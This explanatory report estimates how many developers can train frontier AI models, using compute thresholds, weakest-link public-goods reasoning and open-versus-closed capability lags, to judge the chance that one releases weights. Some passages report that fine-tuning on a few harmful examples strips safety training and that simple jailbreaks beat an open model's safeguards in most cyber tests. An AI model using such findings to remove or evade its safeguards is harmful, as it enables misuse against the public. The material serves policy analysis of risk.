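# How many actors can train frontier AI models, and what that means for the chance that one will release the weights

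## Open weights, training compute, and why one holdout can be enough

A frontier AI model is among the most capable of its time, and few organisations can build one. Some keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it so that anyone can download, run and change it. Some proposals, such as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), would keep the most capable tier of models closed and leave less capable ones open. An international limit of this sort could fail if a single capable developer ignored it. How likely that is depends on how many such developers there are and how inclined each of them is to publish, both of which are hard to estimate.

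### Weights and their release

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data and feedback on its answers. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

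Training a model is slow and expensive, but the resulting weights are files that are quick and cheap to copy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a 1.56-terabyte download according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters (here called weights) for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, which someone would need to rebuild the model from scratch. Using the model or retraining it for a new purpose requires only the weights, so a limit on release has to cover them.

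A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, cap their requests, cut off accounts, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists these controls and points out that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI had no way to withdraw it, as it could have done with a hosted model.

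A copy of a model keeps the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but that training is easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. The finding is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, which produced the framework with the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, is a developer that publishes weights itself and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

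### Measuring a training run

The usual yardstick for who can produce such a model is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip.) A rule of thumb gives the total:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training, a token being a word or a piece of one. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more. The rule ignores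 some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which is small when the model is large relative to that length.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and the result by six, gives a training compute of about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The same calculation for a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens gives about 10^25 FLOP, one of the thresholds that regulators use.

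Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the developer achieves. The Commission's example assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and that the developer achieves half of it. At that rate, ten thousand chips would take a little over three weeks to perform 10^25 operations. Which method outsiders can use depends on whether the developer has disclosed details of the model or of the hardware.

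The number of parameters used for each token can be much smaller than a model's total parameter count. Many recent models divide much of the network into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them; Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Putting the total parameter count of such a model into the formula would greatly overstate its training compute. The Commission's measure of training compute, however, understates what a newcomer must spend, because it lets developers leave out failed experiments and exploratory research whose lessons only the researchers carry forward.

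### The lowest dyke on the island

Suppose ten organisations can train frontier models and nine of them withhold the weights. In many joint efforts, cooperation by nine out of ten participants would secure most of the benefit. Whether that is true here depends on how the contributions combine, and economists who study public goods have terms for the different ways they can.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Whiteside (2009), in a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the lighthouse as the classic example. An earlier economist, Jack Hirshleifer, had sorted public goods by whether their supply depends on everyone's total effort, the best single effort, or the weakest. Barrett applied the same scheme to countries, and Anomaly (2009) summarises his cases in another review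 of the book. Slowing climate change takes total effort, so it can succeed without a small country like Monaco. Deflecting an asteroid takes one country with a good enough missile. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the disease can spread again from the last place that harbours it.

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-effort rule with an island called Anarchia, an example Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along a stretch of the coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so the extra height of everyone else's dyke is wasted. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what the community gets.

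Restraint on release has the same form. Let F be the capability of the strongest model in existence and cᵢ the capability of the best model that developer i publishes, or zero if it publishes nothing. The best model the public can use has capability max cᵢ, so the gap between the public and the frontier is F − max cᵢ. This equals min (F − cᵢ), the smallest gap between any one developer's published models and the frontier. One developer that publishes at the frontier reduces the gap to zero, however careful the others have been. A developer that does so despite a limit the others observe is a holdout, whether it refused to join or joined and broke its word.

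The comparison with disease shows why the number of developers matters so much. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) explains that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate smallpox, so success depended on help from others. With model weights, a lack of capacity is not a problem, because a country or company that cannot obtain a frontier model cannot release its weights. Each actor that gains the ability is one more that has to be kept from releasing them.

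Economists tend to be fairly hopeful about weakest-link goods. In the two-player version that Brooks reproduces, each player pays 1 to contribute and receives 2 if both do, so a player who contributes alone loses 1. Nobody can free-ride, because a player who shirks loses the good too, and a player who expects the other to contribute does best by contributing. This supposes that both players want the dyke, whereas a developer may not want a limit on release. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution on what a company short of chips gains from publishing its model. Other firms run the model on their own hardware and so spread it much further than the company could. Such a developer profits from release and may sincerely believe that it does more good than harm. Bengio and colleagues give that view some support, since open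 weights help poorer research groups and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Barrett's book has separate chapters on weakest links and on mutual restraint, or what states ought not to do. That separation seems right, because one developer can defeat a limit on release, as one player can with the dyke, but the developer may gain by doing so.

### When one release matters less

Brooks objects to the island story because an islander can build a wall around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. Two owners on a square island would then build five sides of wall instead of four, but the lowest dyke would no longer determine whether everyone floods.

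The equivalent for AI is defence at home, such as faster repair of software flaws or screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Under Tse and colleagues' test for acceptable risk, whether a model is safe to publish depends partly on how well prepared a society is. These defences are still weak, though, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI.

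The released model may also be far behind the frontier. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds very little risk if it only reproduces what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. In the notation above, cᵢ is then well below F and most of the distance remains. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap between open models and the frontier at less than a year. By July, after the announcement of Kimi K3, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put it at perhaps three to five months, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four and more likely six. A few months gives useful warning, but it is hard to call that safety. Comparing a release with the closed frontier also understates the risk it adds, because closed models come with monitoring and a published copy does not. For someone with bad intentions, the better comparison is with the best model already available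 for download.

The largest open models also require substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which limits who can misuse them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. These requirements would exclude most individual criminals but very few governments. They are a weak barrier, however, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for everyone else. Commercial hosts will also rent out access to a big open model, although they can monitor their customers.

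Finally, other models may soon surpass the released one. If a stronger open model was coming within weeks anyway, the holdout's release mainly makes these capabilities available a little sooner. If closed models pull ahead, defenders who use them may find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers with the older model can exploit them. This defense works better for software than for biology, where dangerous instructions stay dangerous after a better model appears.

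Economists also describe a less strict case, the weaker-link good, in which the lowest contribution matters most but the others still matter. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, put dike building itself in that class. Restraint on release probably belongs there too. It comes closest to Hirshleifer's strict rule when the published model is near the frontier, cheap to run and unlikely to be overtaken soon. There is little reason to count a developer whose release would meet none of those conditions.

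### From a count to a probability

Let n be the number of potential releasers, meaning actors that hold the weights of a frontier-capable model or could obtain them. Let p be the propensity of each one, the probability that it publishes within some stated period, such as a year. One actor holds back with probability 1 − p. If the actors decide independently, all n hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one release is whatever remains:

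**P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of releasing its weights, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two actors, 40% with ten and 79% with thirty. The 5% is an illustration, and a different value would change these results considerably.

| Propensity of each actor (p) | 2 actors | 10 actors | 30 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
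| 5% | 10% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 96% |

The chance that every actor holds back is much lower than the reliability of any single actor would suggest. If thirty actors each hold back with 95% probability, independently of one another, all thirty do so only 21% of the time. A strict weakest-link good needs all thirty, so it is supplied only that often, whereas the same actors would on average supply 95% of a good that depended on their total effort.

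If each actor has a 5% chance of releasing its weights, the chance that at least one does passes 50% with the fourteenth actor. Each additional actor adds less than the one before. Going from two actors to ten adds about 30 percentage points, while going from thirty to thirty-eight adds about 7, so a miscount changes the estimate most when the true number is small. Lower propensity can make up for a larger pool, but it has to fall steeply. To keep the chance of any release below 10%, two actors can each have a propensity of about 5%, but ten actors need to be near 1% and thirty near a third of 1%.

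The formula is exact only under three conditions. First, n must be known, which is difficult because developers disclose little and an actor may hold the weights for a model it didn't train. Second, every actor must have the same p, but some companies have built a business on publishing weights, while others have never published those of a leading model. Third, the decisions must be independent, and they aren't if one government can decide for several companies.

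## What makes a developer frontier-capable

The number of actors that could release a frontier model depends on how "frontier" is defined. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely watched index, but Moonshot probably trained it with too little compute for it to count as a frontier model under Californian law. Definitions of frontier capability differ mainly in whether the threshold stays fixed as technology advances or moves with the strongest models.

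### Fixed thresholds

An absolute definition keeps the bar in the same place from year to year. With compute as the measure, developer i passes if

**Cᵢ > T**

where Cᵢ is the training compute of its largest model and T is a fixed number of operations. The bar can also be a capability, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw without human help.

The EU's AI Act sets the threshold T at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and the resulting extra duties have applied since August 2025 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

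American rules have used a figure ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, imposed requirements on models above the same threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, still uses the figure and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

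Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training begins, when there is no finished model to test.

### Thresholds that move

A frontier-relative definition compares a developer with whoever is strongest at the time. One version uses a share of the largest training run to date. If that run took Cₘₐₓ operations and the share is a tenth, developer i passes if

**Cᵢ ≥ Cₘₐₓ / 10**

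Kumar and Manning estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. At that pace, a record-setting run has less than a tenth of the compute of the new record after about a year and a half, so a developer has to keep training bigger models to remain frontier-capable.

Another version measures a developer's lag, which is the time since any model first scored as high on some test as the developer's best model does. A developer passes if its lag is, say, six months or less. Outsiders can calculate this without knowing anything about how the developer trained the model.

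The simplest definition is rank, such as a place in the top ten of a capability index. Rank is a poor basis for counting developers, because a top ten always has ten models and one company can hold several places. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the index of the research group Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By November, another Anthropic model had set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic then held two of the highest places but was still only one company deciding whether to release weights.

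### Danger or the lead

A limit might be meant to keep one dangerous ability out of public hands. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from Z.ai had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

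Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open models. But Epoch AI reached a similar view of the model's abilities in its own controlled test. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

GLM-5.3 was well behind the leaders when it did this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* matches its score to the closed frontier of half a year earlier. That is a large gap in a contest over who leads in AI, but it made no difference to Firefox users because the exploits still worked. Estimating how many developers could release such a tool to the public therefore requires an absolute test of capability, because the harm comes from what the model can do.

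The number of developers that have passed an absolute test can only rise. A few may close or merge, but the rest keep their know-how, and better chips and methods make it easier for others to pass. Under a relative test, newcomers may only replace developers that have fallen behind. Kumar and Manning forecast that, up to 2028, the number of new models above a fixed compute line will grow every year, while the number trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run will stay at a median of 14 to 16 a year. They count models instead of developers, and their data end in 2023, so the contrast between a growing count and a steady one is more reliable than the numbers.

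A relative test suits a government or company that wants to preserve a lead, because a rival's two-year-old model hardly affects that lead, whatever harm the model can do. A rule can also combine the two kinds of test, as China's draft export rule does.

The absolute test is better for estimating the odds of a dangerous release, although a given capability becomes less dangerous as defences improve. The bar would then have to rise, and some developers would drop out of the count.

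### Kimi K3 under both kinds of test

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. It passes some of the tests above and fails others.

| Test | Kind | K3 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Absolute | Probably passes |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Absolute | Very probably fails |
| Takes full control of target software in a security test | Absolute | Fails |
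| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Relative | Probably fails |
| No more than six months behind on general ability | Relative | Passes |
| Top three on a general index | Relative | Passes |

The compute results are uncertain because Moonshot has disclosed so little. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Tencent Technology (2026), in a Chinese-language guide to the model's training, notes that Moonshot gave neither the number of training tokens nor the number of chips. The rule of thumb for training compute then leaves one unknown, the number of tokens D:

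**C ≈ 6 × (104 × 10^9) × D ≈ 6.24 × 10^11 × D**

K3's training compute would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 only at about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained an earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). Training K3 on the same number of tokens would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's 10^25 threshold.

Moonshot probably used more than that. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If K2.5 has the same 32 billion active parameters as K2, it was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. Training K3 on that many tokens would take roughly 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

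The hardware makes 10^26 look even less likely. Tencent Technology supposes that Moonshot had several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. At the speed the European Commission assumes for an H100, 5,000 of them would take about seven weeks to perform 10^25 operations and more than fifteen months to perform 10^26.

K3 also looks small next to the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. K3 would have needed about 80 trillion tokens to reach a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If anyone has trained a larger model since, K3 falls further short.

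K3 scored higher than all this would suggest. It trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but it acknowledges in its launch post on Kimi's website that K3 trails both models overall.

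K3's strengths are also uneven. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks it first for building web pages but 92 rating points behind Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that gap means Fable 5 would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons.

The difference is much larger in computer security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government testing bodies, reports K3's results on 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the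 whole path in one of ten attempts, so it would have passed a security test with a lower bar.

On 1 September, according to Mozilla, four closed models ranked above every open one on the Artificial Analysis index, so K3 had dropped from third to fifth or lower in about six weeks with the same weights. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests behind the index, which may explain some of the drop, but new closed models alone would be enough to cause it.

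### How far open models trail

Most published estimates of the lag between open and closed models fall between two and ten months. Much of that range comes from differences in method.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient towards open models because it counts them as having caught up if they score higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the same data gave a lag of six months.

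The Mozilla report reached a similar figure from different evidence. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Mozilla found that the horizon of closed models was 1.74 times that of open ones and doubled every 5.5 months. A ratio of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, so

**lag ≈ log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 4.4 months**

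Mozilla calls this a simplified reproduction. Mozilla also favours open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But the calculation is easy to check, and the result is close to Epoch AI's. It also shows that the lag can shrink without open models getting any closer in ability. If closed models doubled their horizon every 3.9 months, as Mozilla finds that open ones do, the same ratio of 1.74 would amount to a lag of only about three months.

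Estimates of the lag tend to be shorter when they are made on the day of a release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open release a public closed model had first reached the same score. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Epoch AI's daily average includes these waiting periods. On 3 December, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a six-month cut-off would only just include it.

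Some of the shortest estimates of the gap between open and closed models are based on closed models that are still ahead. Shen quotes the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, who wrote after K3's announcement that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Fable 5 was about five weeks old at the time, which makes the figure understandable, but K3 had not matched it, and how long an open model would take to do so was still unknown. The newest closed model that K3 had matched was about three months old.

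Extrapolation has not worked well either. Dborin's *Prediction* discusses a chart on which one index's trend closes the gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026, although the average gap across 18 benchmarks stayed at just under five months. On that date, Raschka found the best open model three months behind.

The choice of benchmark affects the measured lag at least as much as the arithmetic does. *How far behind are open models?* records when closed and open models first reached a series of score thresholds on 17 benchmarks. Open models reached them four to six months later on public benchmarks and eight to ten months later on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. However, outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which would lower the models'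 scores on private tests and make the lag there look longer than it is.

A single model's lag behind the frontier can vary by test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's overall measure. On short security tasks, it matched a closed model five months older, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In AISI's simulated network attack, it did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been at the frontier for such work. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

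Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in security through most of 2025 and four to seven by mid-2026. After K3, Interconnects estimated the general gap at three to five months, down from six to nine. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, and Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. The gap could be growing on private tests while shrinking in security, since the two involve different abilities.

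All these estimates leave out closed models that the public cannot use. Epoch AI points out that leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, so its figure is probably too low. The leading open developers seem to trail the public frontier by three to six months on general ability, and by longer on unfamiliar tests. A definition with a six-month cut-off would therefore include them on some measures and exclude them on others.

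### Why compute is a weakening guide

Compute and capability are now only loosely related. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4 scores 147 with about 5 × 10^26. The two are statistically indistinguishable in ability, although Grok 4 took roughly 86 times as much compute. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, the difference is still very large.

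Part of the explanation is that K2.5 came out half a year later, and developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Moonshot says in its launch post on Kimi's website that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which was a year older. If so, 10^25 operations used on K3 achieved about as much as 2.5 × 10^25 would have with the older methods. Such gains gradually bring the compute needed for a given capability below any fixed threshold. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can have the same effect.

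More of the work also happens after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Moonshot ran this stage for K3 inside 51 million small virtual machines, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The EU and California both count this compute towards their thresholds, but an outsider who multiplies parameters by pre-training tokens misses it. K3's total compute is therefore higher than the estimates above, by an unknown amount.

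Developers may define training compute differently from regulators. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot groups reinforcement learning with the compute used to run the model, as post-deployment compute. A "training" figure that excluded reinforcement learning would be lower than the one the law requires.

Compute used at run time also affects what a model can do, but it doesn't count towards any of the thresholds. A model given more tokens can reason for longer, try more approaches and correct more of its mistakes. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network, which cost about $85 for the closed Claude Opus models and an estimated $46 for the open GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer of the two Opus models up to step 11 and then stalled, so more tokens cannot make up for every weakness. Still, a model that fails a capability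 test with few tokens may pass with more, so a test for frontier capability has to specify how many tokens the model may use.

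## How many organisations and countries have crossed the thresholds

Training compute may be becoming a less reliable guide to a model's ability, but most public counts of frontier developers still depend on it. Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2025, twelve organisations in four countries had trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP. Of these, xAI had also passed 10^26, and Anthropic possibly had too. More have probably joined them since, though the evidence for 2026 is patchier.

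### How Epoch AI builds its list

Epoch AI began with developers it knew had enough hardware. It reviewed every recent release from seven of them: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other known developers more briefly. To find developers it had missed, it searched public leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to have passed 10^25 FLOP. It searched Chinese leaderboards separately, with a slightly lower cutoff.

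The next step is to estimate each model's training compute. Where a developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb based on their product, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. For GPT-4, it used the number of chips and how long they ran. For Mistral Large, a French model, it used the known cost of training and a cloud provider's prices.

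Several leading developers publish none of these details, so Epoch AI estimates their models' training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find how much compute would produce the undisclosed model's score. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. Newer models score higher with the same compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

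Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models whose training compute it knew, then estimating that compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. Errors that large can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold of 10^25 operations, as happened in two of the five tests on models below it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and one of the Llama 3 models took 6.3 × 10^24 but was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25.

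Benchmark scores are a poor guide to the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher partly because they use more compute at run time. Video generators have no common benchmarks. The list therefore gives no training compute estimate for eight models, among them o1 and Google's video generator Veo 2. It includes them because their quality and their developers' hardware make a training run of that size likely.

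In about June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, without counting retrained versions of the same model separately. It also found 22 models that it believed were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out.

### From 33 models to twelve organisations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, so grouping the list by developer better shows the number of actors. The largest estimates below exclude models without a figure.

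| Organisation | Country | Models, mid-2025 | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
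| Z.ai | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Half of these organisations are within a factor of three of the threshold: ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei, Aramco and Inflection. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* allows for an error of that size even in the entries it labels most confident. The true number in mid-2025 could therefore have been several lower than twelve, although it is unlikely that all six estimates are too high. The 22 doubtful models could also make the true number higher.

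Epoch AI has no high-precision estimate for any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but all three would stay on the list even if the estimates for their largest models were double the true values. Only the weak estimates for smaller developers near the threshold could change the count.

The number of countries depends partly on how models are assigned to them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) treats DeepMind's models as British until its merger with Google Brain in April 2023 and as multinational afterwards. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) credits a model to every country where its authors' institutions are based. Under that rule, Britain would probably become a fifth country on the list, even though no new organisation had crossed the threshold.

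### The 10^25 line since mid-2025

Moonshot has probably become the thirteenth organisation to cross 10^25 FLOP since then, based on a rough estimate of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for Kimi K3. There are likely to be others. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, though many would come from companies that had already crossed it.

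The European Commission should have a better count than any outsider, because the AI Act requires companies to tell the Commission about any model in the most advanced class while they are still building it. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, it must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No list appeared to be public by early December 2026.

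The closest thing to a count of companies with models above 10^25 FLOP is the number that received the Commission's first formal requests for information in August 2026. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) puts it at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and notes that the Commission did not release the full list. But not all of them necessarily have a model above the threshold. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The figure is therefore best treated as a rough ceiling on the number of companies that the Commission places in the systemic-risk category.

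The Commission has also published a list of the companies that signed its code of practice (IDPC, *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies*, 2025). Signing is voluntary and the code also covers less advanced models, so the signatories are not the same group as the companies that have crossed the thresholds.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But by the middle of that year, Epoch AI's list already had 33 models above the EU's threshold.

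The most recent public series on countries, updated by Our World in Data in September 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It includes 20 countries and territories, among them Bulgaria, Finland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Training at that scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the series is closer to a list of places where someone can train a large language model at all.

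The number of countries seems to have grown slowly. Rahman and colleagues found models from 18 countries in April 2024, and Our World in Data's total more than two years later was 20. The comparison is rough because the two sources may assign joint projects to countries differently. The number of models grew much faster. Rahman and colleagues counted 81 above 10^23 FLOP, while The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* later gave Epoch AI's total as at least 201. Most of the growth in models has therefore come from countries that were already on the list.

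Of the 20 countries listed, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models, according to Poleg's analysis of Epoch AI data up to August 2026. This concentration does little to protect a limit on releasing weights, because a single developer in any other country could still defeat it.

### The 10^26 line

Far fewer organisations have passed 10^26 FLOP, and sources disagree about which ones. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model above this threshold in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the first was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The mid-2025 list had one more, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but Epoch AI thought its compute could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

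After California passed SB 53 in September 2025, Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, counted three models that met the law's thresholds, from companies "like OpenAI and xAI". *SB 53 FAQs*, which covers an earlier draft of the law, also lists OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have trained models that large. OpenAI was probably included because of GPT-4.5, which appears in Shen and Lim's chart of Epoch AI data. But the mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25, below the compute threshold. A revision that put it above the threshold would be well within the usual error of these estimates, and with so few companies involved, it would change the count considerably.

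| Date | Threshold | Organisations or countries above it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 10^25 | 1 organisation: OpenAI (US) |
| Mid-2025 | 10^25 | 12 organisations in 4 countries |
| July 2026 | 10^25 | At least 13, if Kimi K3 passed and the earlier estimates hold |
| 2024 | 10^26 | None known |
| February 2025 | 10^26 | 1 organisation: xAI (US) |
| Mid-2025 | 10^26 | xAI and possibly Anthropic (both US) |
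| Autumn 2025 | 10^26 | At least 2 organisations: OpenAI and xAI (both US) |
| September 2026 | 10^23 | 20 countries and territories |

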